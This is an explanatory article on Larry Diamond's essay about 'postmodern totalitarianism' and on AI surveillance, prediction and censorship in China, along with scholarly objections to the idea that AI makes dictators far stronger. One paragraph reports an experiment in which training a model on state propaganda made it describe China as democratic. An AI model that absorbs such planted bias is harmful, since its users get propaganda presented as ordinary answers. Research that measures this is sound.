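# Larry Diamond's "The Threat of Postmodern Totalitarianism": AI surveillance and the appearance of free choice

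## Diamond's essay and its argument

"The Threat of Postmodern Totalitarianism" is a short essay by the American political sociologist Larry Diamond about what social media and artificial intelligence (AI) are doing to political freedom. It appeared in January 2019 in the *Journal of Democracy*, a quarterly that Diamond co-founded. Diamond warns that mass data and AI could give governments a new form of total control over society, with China as his main example.

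The essay introduces three other articles published with it under the shared title "The Road to Digital Unfreedom". The National Endowment for Democracy, an American organisation that supports democrats abroad and co-publishes the journal, called Diamond's piece an "overview essay" when it announced the issue. Ronald Deibert wrote the article on the trade in personal data behind social media, Steven Feldstein the one on the spread and abuse of AI, and Xiao Qiang the one on the Chinese state's system of monitoring. Diamond's essay runs from page 20 to 24. It reports no new data, so readers who want evidence for its claims about China have to look in Xiao's article or other sources.

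Diamond has studied the rise and failure of democracies for more than forty years, mostly at Stanford University. He served as a governance adviser in Iraq in 2004 and later founded a Stanford programme on technology and political freedom. When Ge asked him about Xi Jinping's hold on power in *Democracy in Blue Jeans w/ Larry Diamond*, an interview of August 2025, Diamond declined to take a strong view because, he said, "I'm not a China scholar."

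### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Much of the essay's argument depends on the word "totalitarianism", which political scientists use more narrowly than newspapers do. An authoritarian regime monopolises political power but leaves much of private life alone. The generals who ruled many Latin American countries in the twentieth century, for example, crushed opposition but took little interest in the private lives of people who obeyed. A totalitarian regime seeks to control private as well as public life. EBSCO's *Characteristics of Totalitarianism* lists the usual means: a single party, often under a dictator, an official ideology that tells people what to believe, a police force that uses terror, a monopoly on communication and extensive control of the economy.

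Scholars have disagreed about whether the distinction between authoritarian and totalitarian regimes is worth keeping. During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick used it to defend American support for some dictators. She argued that destabilising an authoritarian ally might only bring a much worse totalitarian regime to power. Her critics on the left wanted to put both types into one category, "autocratic". The American Interest's *Why We Need Totalitarianism* (2015) mostly supports Kirkpatrick's position, with the caveat that "it's complicated".

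For Diamond, the distinction matters in China. The German journalist Kai Strittmatter, who reported from Beijing for many years, told Literary Hub, in *Kai Strittmatter on Life in China's Surveillance State*, that "totalitarian" became a nonsensical word for the country after Mao Zedong, when it was still a dictatorship but had a civil society. Strittmatter thinks totalitarianism is now returning by digital means. *Life in China's Surveillance State* (2019), a RealClearBooks review of his book, describes the change as a move from "networked authoritarianism", a term of the internet scholar Rebecca MacKinnon, to "networked totalitarianism". Calling China's digital surveillance totalitarian therefore means claiming that the party is taking back the part of life it let go after Mao, or at least acquiring the tools to do so.

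### From "liberation technology" to the "citizen score"

Diamond's earlier *Liberation Technology* (2010) was more hopeful. It defined liberation technology as any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom, by which he mostly meant computers, the internet and mobile phones. It opened with an example from China. In March 2003, police in Guangzhou stopped Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not produce a temporary living permit, and sent him to a detention centre, where he died three days later after a brutal beating. A liberal newspaper exposed the killing, the story spread through websites and chat rooms, and an online petition against the detention rules gathered wide support. By June, the government had announced that it would close all such centres, of which there were more than eight hundred.

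Diamond also cited *Malaysiakini*, an online newspaper that two journalists started with about $9,000 of their own money. By 2008 it had become the most visited news site in Malaysia, where the ruling coalition dominated print and broadcasting. Another of his examples was Manila in January 2001, where text messages helped bring more than a million people onto the streets within four days, and President Joseph Estrada lost office.

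The article also described the internet's dangers. Diamond reported that the editor who had exposed Sun's death went to jail. He wrote that China had 50,000 internet police and that the regime paid a quarter of a million people to post favourable comments. He also described dictatorships sharing their "worst practices" and buying surveillance equipment from Western firms. Totalitarian regimes had used radio and television for "fanatical mobilization and total state control", he wrote, and authoritarian states could use digital tools to similar effect. He saw democrats and autocrats as competing to master the technology, and thought political organisation and strategy would help decide who won.

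Diamond's optimism about China rested largely on the volume of online communication. He called online control there "quasi-Orwellian", but argued that there was "simply too much communication and networking online" for the state to monitor and censor all of it, and that young users kept finding ways round the censors. The argument is good as long as people do the reading, because fifty thousand police cannot follow 380 million internet users. It weakens if software can sort the messages, faces and purchases and pass only the suspicious ones to an officer.

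In February 2018, Diamond described such a system in *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, an article for *The Atlantic* written with the Stanford student and researcher Anna Mitchell. They asked readers to imagine a government that rates everyone's trustworthiness. In this scenario, private companies comb people's social media and shopping data to calculate a "citizen score". A high score brings faster internet or a quicker visa to Europe, and posting about politics without a permit lowers the score. Street cameras match jaywalkers' faces to a national database. Diamond and Mitchell wrote that this "may be China in a few years."

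The article, which Defense One (2018) republished, covers existing systems, a government plan and speculation. The cameras already existed. Diamond and Mitchell cited an industry estimate of 176 million, with a plan for 450 million by 2020, and a statement from Beijing's public security bureau that cameras covered the whole city. Sesame Credit, a scoring app from the e-commerce company Alibaba, also existed, and they treated it as a private forerunner of the state's scheme. The government's single score for each citizen was still a plan, and they wrote without qualification that it would be mandatory by 2020. They made clear that other details were guesswork. Commentators had speculated that buying nappies might raise a score and buying video games might lower it, and a friend's anti-government post might also count against a person.

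Their central worry was self-censorship, which they considered "exactly the point of the program". People who expect the state to read their data and punish them for it will stop saying critical things. They also warned that Chinese technology would reach other authoritarian governments. In China itself, citizens stood to lose the "modicum of freedom" they had gained since Mao, the same private space that separates authoritarian from totalitarian rule.

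### The argument of the 2019 essay

The *Atlantic* article dealt with one country, but Diamond (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, starts from the worldwide loss of faith in social media. He writes that people had once hailed these tools as "a great force for human empowerment and liberation" but had rapidly come to see them as a major threat to democracy and freedom. His own view had changed in much the same way since 2010.

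Diamond traces the trouble to the companies' "deeply problematic business model". *To free or not to free*, Figueredo Rodríquez's 2022 review of the essay, quotes him as saying that the platforms depend on "deep and relentless surveillance of consumers' personal data to target advertisements". The more time people spend on a platform, the more advertisements the company can show them and the more it learns about them, so it designs the platform to hold their attention. According to the review, the algorithms steer what users see and so reproduce echo chambers. Rewards at unpredictable intervals, like a slot machine's payouts, keep people coming back, and a stream of shocking, infuriating or funny material keeps them on the platform.

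Diamond then sets out three harms to democracies, which Democracy Digest's *'Postmodern totalitarianism'* reproduces in his own words:

- People gather in echo chambers that reinforce what they already think. Diamond is careful here. He grants that social scientists disagree about whether politics is more polarised online than offline, a reservation that drops out of Figueredo Rodríquez's account.
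- Anyone can publish without an editor. Newspapers and cable channels build echo chambers too, but they tend to keep some control over tone and substance. Online, "anything goes".
- Organised groups, foreign governments among them, can exploit the missing filters. His example is the Kremlin and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian operation that posted under false identities, in elections in the United States and much of Europe.

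None of these harms amounts to totalitarianism or requires much AI. The essay's argument about totalitarianism depends on the data that companies collect. Once they have recorded what hundreds of millions of people read, buy and say, a government has an obvious interest in obtaining the records, and AI makes it practical to search them for signs of disloyalty. A democracy has courts and a press to resist this, whereas the Chinese party-state can require companies to help.

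Diamond's example is China's "rapidly expanding projects of digital surveillance and social control", especially the Social Credit System, a set of government programmes that record the conduct of people and firms and reward or punish them for it. In Figueredo Rodríquez's retelling, the state monitors people's digital traces for evidence of their "political and social reliability". He also discusses the state's power over the internet itself, since a government that controls access can censor it, track opponents through it or cut it off.

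Writing in January 2019, Diamond asserts much of this as fact: that the platforms depend on personal data, that Russia had interfered in elections, that authoritarian governments were benefiting from advances in AI, and that Chinese surveillance was growing fast. He is more cautious in predicting totalitarianism. According to the journal's abstract, the new technologies "have the potential to fuel" it, but the abstract gives no date and no test for telling when it has arrived. The abstract also calls China a vivid illustration of postmodern totalitarianism, so a reader could easily conclude that it already existed there.

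The Social Credit System shows how a planned system can be confused with an existing one. Figueredo Rodríquez reports Diamond's example in the present tense, as a system that scores citizens' trustworthiness, though the wording may be hers. But the abstract of Xiao's article in the same issue as Diamond's essay, *The Road to Digital Unfreedom: President Xi's Surveillance State*, describes officials as still "at work on" a system "intended to assess the conduct of every Chinese citizen".

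### What "postmodern" adds

The abstract uses the phrase "postmodern totalitarianism" in quotation marks without defining it. Diamond came closest to defining it in a July 2019 interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, reprinted in News Paper's *The wrong US response to Russia and China* (2019), when he described China as a state where "George Orwell meets Aldous Huxley". People in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are constantly watched and afraid, while those in Huxley's *Brave New World* have drugs, sex and entertainment, and hardly notice that anyone controls them.

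Postmodern totalitarianism would be control of a society through AI and mass data while citizens keep the appearance of free choice. The word "postmodern" distinguishes it from twentieth-century totalitarianism, which filled the streets with marches and the radio with speeches, and which nobody could mistake for freedom. Under the postmodern form, people would still shop, travel and chat online, and the state would get its information from these activities.

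The 2018 article gives an idea of how this might work for one person. She buys things, takes trains and posts messages as she likes. Companies and cameras record it, and software combines the records into a profile. The state attaches consequences to the profile, perhaps a faster visa or a refused plane ticket. Nobody orders her to drop an outspoken friend or delete a post. She works out the consequences of keeping them and acts accordingly, so from outside it looks like her own decision. Diamond and Mitchell could even imagine Chinese citizens boasting about their official scores.

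The Orwell and Huxley halves of this idea are hard to reconcile. People censor themselves because they know that someone is watching and they fear a penalty, but to feel free they would have to forget about the surveillance. Perhaps the two halves apply to different people. Diamond had observed in 2010 that most young Chinese internet users were "apolitical and cautious", and someone who never wanted to criticise the party may seldom run into the limits, while an activist runs into them daily. On that reading, the majority feel free enough, and fear restrains a minority. This would make the idea consistent, but Diamond does not spell it out in the interview or in the *Atlantic* article.

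The often-repeated statement that freedom "becomes an illusion" is Figueredo Rodríquez's wording, not Diamond's. She also switches from "postmodern totalitarianism" to "postmodern authoritarianism" as if they meant the same thing, and so loses the claim about private life that makes Diamond's term worth arguing about.

### How Diamond's view has developed

Diamond did not make AI the centre of his account of democracy's troubles. In the title of his book *Ill Winds*, also from 2019, he blames "Russian Rage, Chinese Ambition, and American Complacency". When he presented the book in London that June, in a talk transcribed in the Henry Jackson Society's *Democracy and the Authoritarian Ill Winds* (2019), he stressed that the Russian and Chinese governments had serious weaknesses of their own, because of "endemic corruption" and a lack of intrinsic legitimacy. A year after the essay, in *Breaking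 Out of the Democratic Slump*, Diamond (2020) wrote that regimes such as China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were growing more repressive, "often aided by new digital technologies of surveillance and control", but he put much of the blame for democracy's decline on populist leaders who win elections and then dismantle the checks on their power.

Diamond's 2019 essay treated totalitarianism in China as a possibility, but by 2025 he was describing the country as neo-totalitarian. In a September 2019 interview, available as Democracy Works' *China's threat to democracies around the world* (2024), he said China was becoming "more authoritarian even neo-totalitarian" and gave the Social Credit System as the first of several reasons. In April 2025, at the event behind the Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025), he called it "a neo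 totalitarian system" and said he did not think the description misplaced. That August, he described it to Ge as "a full-on Leninist, neo-totalitarian regime".

Other specialists share Diamond's view that China is totalitarian again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Totalism and State-Society Relations in China* cites the political scientist David Shambaugh, who calls the period since 2012 a "neo-totalitarian era". Minxin Pei, a scholar of Chinese politics, argues in his book *The Broken China Dream* that China under Xi has returned to totalitarianism. But according to the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast*, Pei's requirements for the label include an all-encompassing ideology and a Leninist party-state, in which a disciplined party controls the government and much of society. A state could meet both requirements without AI, using paper files and informers. Diamond's own reasons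 in 2019 also included the repression of religious and cultural minorities and the concentration of power under Xi. So he and Pei could both be right that China is totalitarian again even if the 2019 essay is wrong about how much of that is due to AI.

Diamond has also grown more worried that the technology will spread to other countries. In 2025 he told the Hoover audience that the transfer of surveillance tools from China to less technologically advanced countries was accelerating, and that some of the buyers were formally democracies. He said that if the balance of power kept shifting towards the autocracies, democratic governments would have less leverage to restrain the trade, and perhaps less will to help the people living under surveillance.

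## The case that AI gives rulers much greater control

The fullest explanations of how AI might produce such control come from other writers, beginning with Xiao Qiang and Steven Feldstein in the same issue of the journal. Their case starts from the enormous amount of work it takes to watch a whole population. In the twentieth century, people had to do nearly all of that work.

Surveillance in East Germany took a great deal of labour. The secret police, the Stasi, could record a conversation, but an officer then had to listen to the tape and interpret it. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, Weber (2025) estimates that the Stasi had one officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 counting informers and part-time spies. A decade ago, China had about two million uniformed police, slightly less than one for every 700 people. It would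 have needed more than eight million to match the Stasi's ratio of officers. The comparison is rough because it sets secret police against ordinary police, but it gives an idea of how much labour software would have to replace.

### Fewer people to pay and to trust

In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, Feldstein (2019), a former official in the US State Department's human rights bureau, calls the new systems "a game-changer" for governments that want to crush opposition. In a passage quoted in the preface to *Journal of Democracy em Português* (2019), he argues that AI repression needs far fewer people, less physical harassment and less money than the conventional kind, yet may reach further.

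A ruler who needs fewer people to keep control also has to trust fewer people. Economists call this reliance on others a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the ruler) depends on agents who have their own interests. A force large enough to put down an uprising could also join it, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd from their own town. Feldstein's separate April 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, lists help with this loyalty problem first among AI's advantages to autocrats, ahead of its lower cost. If software finds the organisers before an uprising starts, the ruler may never have to rely on troops to stop it.

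Rulers can also use AI to monitor their own officials. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe a system that prosecutors in Shanghai use to review evidence and recommend sentences. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case after the system recommends prosecution must explain why and send a form to a superior. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that China's police platforms serve a similar purpose. Xi has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy beneath him, and AI gives the central leadership a better view of that bureaucracy. They call this a workaround and warn that it may create new vulnerabilities.

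The evidence for smaller security forces is much weaker. Feldstein's examples from 2018 were mostly announcements: a Malaysian force planned to compare body-camera images with a central database, Singapore planned to put facial recognition on its lampposts, and Zimbabwe reportedly signed a deal with a Chinese supplier. Weber infers from China's growing security budget that its police numbers have probably grown over the past decade too. The party seems to have used the savings to watch more people, which puts dissidents at greater risk, but the ruler still has to trust as many police as before.

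### From raw data to a named person

Much of the data comes from companies. Deibert, in his article for the same series, asks why a government would build its own surveillance system when the private sector offers one. He describes a 2016 Chinese cybersecurity law that requires companies to hand over users' data when the authorities ask. Weber cites a 2017 intelligence law that compels every Chinese company and citizen to cooperate with the intelligence services.

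The state also collects its own data. In 2019, Xiao, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and founder of the news site *China Digital Times*, listed the main existing tools: video cameras with facial recognition, software that identifies the speaker on a phone call, and a "sweeping and intrusive" programme of DNA collection. China's central bank has also issued a digital currency, which Weber expects will let the state monitor and even control what people buy.

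Police can do little with a recording of a stranger until they can identify the person. In December 2012, a month after Xi became party leader, China's legislature passed rules requiring people to give internet providers their real names to go online by phone or open a social media account. According to Xiao, the same rules made companies do more to remove and report offending posts. Under these rules, anyone who joined an online campaign like the one over Sun Zhigang's death could be identified by name. The state has since extended the real-name principle well beyond the internet. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that people need their national ID to buy SIM cards and even tickets for stand-up comedy.

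On the street, cameras do the same job by matching faces, or the way people walk, to a database. Ryan and colleagues give an example from 2022, when crowds in China protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up sheets of white paper. Police later traced protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. The police had phone trackers and biometric databases as well as cameras, and phones can be tracked even when people cover their faces.

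### Sorting people and predicting trouble

Once the records are linked to names, software can search them for anything unusual. Weber gives the example of an activist who leaves an area that the authorities have marked on a digital map. Even *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a sceptical article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), acknowledges that AI can process vast streams of data as they arrive and automate decisions that once needed human judgement.

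Xiao wrote that officials can use big data to anticipate protests and surges in online opinion, and act before either gets going. In *Behind the Golden Shield*, Schwarck (2017) reports that Meng Jianzhu, then China's security chief, briefed the party's top leadership that year on using AI to predict threats to social order. At the time, the police were still trying to link their surveillance equipment to the personal information in public records.

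The most developed attempt is the "city brain", a control centre that combines data from cameras, energy meters and city records on a live map. Weber writes that hundreds of Chinese cities have one. The city brain in Shanghai's Pudong district opened in 2018 and tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to the number of people in parks. Western journalists reported in 2021 that it had at least 290,000 cameras. Ryan and colleagues found a 2023 procurement document in which one town in the district asked for software that would detect gathering crowds and raise an alarm, which could then be passed to the city brain. The document did not specify what sort of crowd should trigger the alarm. It is good evidence of what the town wanted to buy, but not of how well the alarm works.

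The successes that the police advertise are often simpler than predicting protests. In 2020 the newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that the system in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive on the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. In that case the police already knew whom they were looking for. To predict a protest, the software has to pick out people who have not yet done anything, and it will sometimes be wrong. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* focuses on this difficulty.

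Police have since begun to add language models, the technology behind chatbots, to their systems. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its city brain had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. Ryan and colleagues judge that city brains are still at an early stage of using this kind of AI, and warn that officials and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate.

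The warning applies to much of what has been published in 2026. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that flags an incident as it starts to develop, alerts the police, and reviews footage of any incidents it missed to improve. Companies and state institutions across China have proposed variations on it, but patents and proposals are still only plans. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports that equipment firms at a police exhibition in Beijing in June said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their "core motivation". Ji (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, an article for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls AI a main driver of public safety and points to a 12.8 percent fall in criminal cases in 2025. Crime can fall for many reasons,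 and the national figure cannot show that prediction was one of them.

### Censorship by language model

Censorship is the clearest example of AI overtaking Diamond's old argument that there was too much communication for the state to control. Older filters searched for banned words, and writers evaded them with puns and metaphors. A language model is better at guessing what a sentence means. Weber explains that it can detect anger or dissatisfaction with the political system, which a keyword list would often miss.

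In 2025 a leaked database showed that somebody was building an AI censorship tool. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples for training a model, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who were extorting business owners. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the database sorts content into 38 categories, including harmless ones such as sport. Its exact origin is unknown, so it is hard to tell who used the model or on how many people.

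The evidence about everyday censorship is firmer. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the censoring, scanning posts, flagging likely violations and deleting banned material within seconds. Chinese law makes companies censor their own users, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell smaller firms the software to do it. But Ryan and colleagues also looked at more than a hundred job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to catch satire and coded language, and to read Uyghur and Tibetan. Commercial models handle those languages poorly, so the state is paying for new models, some of which are already being tested.

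Xiao now sees deletion as only part of the problem. At a National Endowment for Democracy event, he described the party's ultimate goal as "state control at machine speed". He also spoke of "semantic sovereignty", or control over what words mean as well as over the flow of information. Chinese models learn from data that leave out sensitive subjects and include propaganda, so a chatbot can give the party's version of events as an ordinary answer. The user sees no deleted post or error message and may not suspect that anything is missing. This fits Diamond's idea of control behind an appearance of free choice better than a street camera does.

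An experiment reported by Fortune (2026) suggests that state propaganda can change a model's answers through its training data. Researchers trained a model on 64,000 additional examples of state-scripted text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the retrained one described China as democratic and mentioned the party's concept of "people's democracy". The researchers could not repeat the experiment on commercial models from American companies, so they compared those models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time. This is consistent with state propaganda having reached foreign models through their training data, but other differences between Chinese and English texts could also contribute.

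However, machine-speed control is still only a goal. Weber notes that chatbots can frustrate censors because their answers are hard to predict. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), which Xiao co-wrote, calls compliance with the censorship rules "a unique and complex challenge" for such services. The speakers at Xiao's event acknowledged that many Chinese people can still reach blocked foreign sites with special software, though the authorities cut it off at politically sensitive moments.

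### Acting early

Warnings are useful to a ruler only if the police can act on them in time. In Hangzhou, the city brain clears a path through traffic for police vehicles. Weber infers that protests therefore have less time to form before officers arrive. He also predicts that links between city brains will make it harder for people to travel to another city to petition the government, a long-standing practice in China.

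Russia is a clearer case of a government acting in advance. The Signal (2023), introducing an interview with Feldstein, reports that Russian authorities first used surveillance technology to identify and detain people who had joined demonstrations. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they began intercepting protesters on the way, before they could demonstrate. This leaves no crowd to film, which helps a government that wants to look popular.

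Rulers still need the police. Xiao stressed in 2019 that the digital tools were used alongside police visits, arrests and personal attacks on critics in the state media. After the white-paper protests, officers went to protesters' homes. The police used AI to identify whom to visit, and a quiet warning was enough for people who now knew that the state could find them.

### Self-censorship

Many people who expect a visit like that will keep quiet without one. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used by governments, including one in China and one in Russia. They argue that AI makes surveillance far cheaper and less labour-intensive, and that this discourages people from speaking freely or taking part in politics. They rely on earlier research for the effect on speech, which is difficult to measure because a person who decides not to post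 something leaves no record of the decision.

Xiao knows self-censorship from his own family. During the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political terror in the 1960s and 1970s, his grandmother remarked at a family gathering that the upheaval had left her with nowhere to live. His parents silenced her at once because they were afraid of punishment. Self-censorship existed before AI, but AI might make the fear behind it reasonable for many more people and sustain that fear without a campaign of terror.

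A recent Chinese law shows how far into private life this control could reach. The Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, forbids parents to instil in their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce such a broad law. This is a claim about what enforcement would require, and the state's models for minority languages were still being developed or tested in late 2025. Even so, parents who think their phone might be listening may avoid sensitive subjects with their children.

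## Objections to the essay and to its view of AI

Diamond's essay seems to have drawn little direct comment. Democracy Digest's *Digital technologies transforming authoritarian arsenal, reshaping democratic politics*, a notice from people connected to the essay's publisher, gives it one sentence. A 2024 survey, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, cites it. The most detailed response seems to be Figueredo Rodríquez's 2022 magazine review. More serious objections come from scholars who dispute the wider belief that AI makes dictators much stronger.

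### Democracies use the same tools

Figueredo Rodríquez finds the essay thought-provoking but disagrees with its emphasis on authoritarian states. She argues that politicians in democracies misuse the same tools, citing American examples. She says the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used psychological profiles and false information to sway voters towards the Republicans in the 2016 presidential election. In 2020, Donald Trump's campaign spread misinformation on social media about his opponent and about voter fraud.

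Diamond did discuss harm within democracies. A good part of the essay covers echo chambers, unedited publishing and the manipulation of elections, and the review itself summarises his criticism of the platforms' business model. The objection still has some force, because his examples are manipulation by a foreign government and state surveillance in China, and elected governments also watch people. *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring. Its targets include journalists and protesters as well as immigrants.

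Figueredo Rodríquez also thinks Diamond overlooks how digital tools can help democracy. Writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, she saw a chance for governments to bring neglected groups into public debate. Her complaint about the essay is fair, though Diamond had devoted most of his 2010 article to the benefits of such tools.

Some specialists on digital repression now give those benefits more weight. Feldstein called AI a "game-changer" for repressive governments in 2019. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) still consider it a crucial tool of repression, but add that it helps activists organise and that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of political communication in China, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that no new technology favours either side from the start. AI helps a state sort information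 but also produces much more information to sort, and Pan thinks nobody knows yet which effect is larger.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian accept that digital surveillance can chill speech and identify opponents, but they doubt that it can predict opposition precisely enough to give a ruler large-scale control.

A prediction system estimates how likely it is that a person or message poses a threat, and somebody has to set the threshold at which the police act. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also marks more harmless people as threats (false positives), and punishing them may cause a backlash. A high threshold harms fewer innocent people but misses more opponents (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

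In an invented example, a city has 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are organising a protest. At the low threshold, the system catches 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. At the high threshold, it catches 50 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of everyone else.

| Threshold | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged |
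|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |
| High | 50 | 50 | about 500 |

At the low threshold, fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are organisers. The high threshold raises that to about one in eleven but misses half the organisers. The low threshold catches 40 more organisers, but it also flags about 9,500 more harmless people. Even a 1 percent error rate flags many harmless people, because they outnumber organisers by almost 10,000 to one.

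Better software would ease the choice. If a system caught the same 90 organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of other people, it would accuse about 100 harmless people, and many rulers would accept that. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that no update will remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people adapt by wearing masks, using coded language or moving to private chats, and officials manipulate the figures their superiors judge them by. These are good reasons to expect errors to persist, but how much trouble the errors cause depends on how accurate the police's systems are, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

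Censorship may make the software less accurate. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, described to Truex an argument for this by the researcher Eddie Yang. A model learns to recognise dissent from examples, and the more people are intimidated into censoring themselves, the fewer examples there are. When a crisis comes and people suddenly speak out, the model is less able to recognise their dissent because it is unlike the training data.

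Pan ran into a false positive herself. She was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall and wanted only ticket prices and opening times, but when Mao Zedong came up in the conversation, the chatbot deleted the whole chat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that in China the dilemma has become bureaucratic. Since March 2022, the country's internet regulator has required major platforms to register details of recommendation systems that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and to report changes. Local officials have strong incentives to prevent protests, so they may flag many people as suspects. When people object, Beijing loosens the controls until the next sensitive moment. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash". The register is only indirect evidence of the cycle, because it covers the algorithms that recommend posts and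 videos rather than the software that police use to pick out suspects.

### The end of zero-covid

Their main example of whiplash is the end of "zero-covid", China's policy of stamping out every outbreak of the virus. Local officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years when protests broke out across the country in November 2022. The protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which signalled dissent without using any forbidden words, so the protests took more effort to suppress. On 7 December, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, an account of the research from Anastasopoulos's university, the University of Georgia, says that AI-enabled monitoring had caused unrest by flagging "enormous portions of the population" as potential risks.

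According to The Diplomat (2022), the government had begun to loosen its zero-covid rules by 7 November, when it ended compulsory regular testing in areas of low and medium risk. Four days later, it shortened quarantines. The big protests came at the end of the month, so they may have hastened the end of zero-covid but did not start the loosening. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention mounting economic and administrative strain.

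Zero-covid is also an awkward example of political prediction. Flagging a possible infection is different from identifying a dissident, and a lockdown confines harmless people by design. Much of the anger was probably about the policy itself, which more accurate software would not have changed.

The protests are more informative about false negatives. The Strategist's *China's zero-Covid mess* (2022) calls them the largest and most politically charged since 1989, and notes that the party apparently did not see them coming despite its surveillance. The surveillance did, however, help the police trace protesters afterwards.

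### Fear without accuracy

A ruler may tolerate false positives. The police do not have to find every organiser if most people are too frightened to join a protest. Foreign Affairs (2020) made this case early, arguing that citizens change their behaviour without physical repression once they assume that software is reading their messages and tracking their movements.

An essay on Schneier on Security describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the surveillance system recognised him at a major intersection and put his face, name and identity number on a large billboard, with a message that he was untrustworthy. Everyone else at the crossing could see what happened to people on a blacklist. The essay also draws on Jon Penney's book *Chilling Effects*, which describes uncertainty as one reason people censor themselves. If so, an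 unpredictable system may frighten people more than an accurate one.

The invented figures show why fear could keep people out of politics even at the low threshold, where a harmless person has a 1 percent chance of being flagged and an organiser has a 90 percent chance. Staying out of politics does not guarantee safety, but it is much safer than organising. Fear would lose this effect only if the police flagged people almost at random, or if so many people were angry that they stopped weighing the risk individually.

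Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that much of this power is a "panopticon bluff". A panopticon is a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching. Governments gain when people believe that nothing escapes surveillance, and their fear of it should shrink as they learn how to evade it. Democratic activists can therefore help by explaining what the systems miss. But knowing the true odds may not reassure people much. In the example, even with the high threshold, the system catches half the organisers, and few people would organise at that risk.

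This reply defends only part of Diamond's idea. He and Mitchell had put self-censorship at the centre of their account in 2018, and self-censorship can persist despite many errors. Errors more easily destroy the appearance of free choice, because each harmless person the police warn learns that the state is watching, and so do the friends she tells.

### Informants and party organisation

Pei questions how much China's surveillance depends on technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he describes the system as above all labour-intensive. He pieced together his evidence from Chinese county yearbooks, which report local achievements, including in policing, and sometimes inadvertently include sensitive figures. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he says "the backbone of the system actually is labor and organization".

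The secret police force is surprisingly small. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives Pei's estimate that the main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents, not many more than the Stasi's 91,000 full-time officers in a far smaller country. The party needs so few agents because it spreads the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned firms. It also recruits informants, most of them unpaid. Pei estimates that the most general category of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people. Party committees at every level of government coordinate this work. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target.

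Cameras cannot easily replace these people. Cameras mostly record what happens in public, and a target can wear a mask or leave a phone at home. Somebody still has to check where a repeat petitioner or a member of a banned sect is. For the same reason, Pei doubts that other governments can buy China's level of control. They can import the equipment, "but they cannot import the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with its reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods. This weakens Diamond's warning about exports, though Pei expects buyers to gain some capacity.

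The best reply to Pei draws on his own concessions that technology has "greatly enhanced" the party's surveillance and that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works because the details are highly classified. Informants and watch lists are much easier to find in yearbooks than software is, so the evidence may make the share of surveillance done by people look larger than it is. That share may also have fallen since Pei gave the interview in February 2024, a year before Hangzhou announced that its city brain had added DeepSeek-R1.

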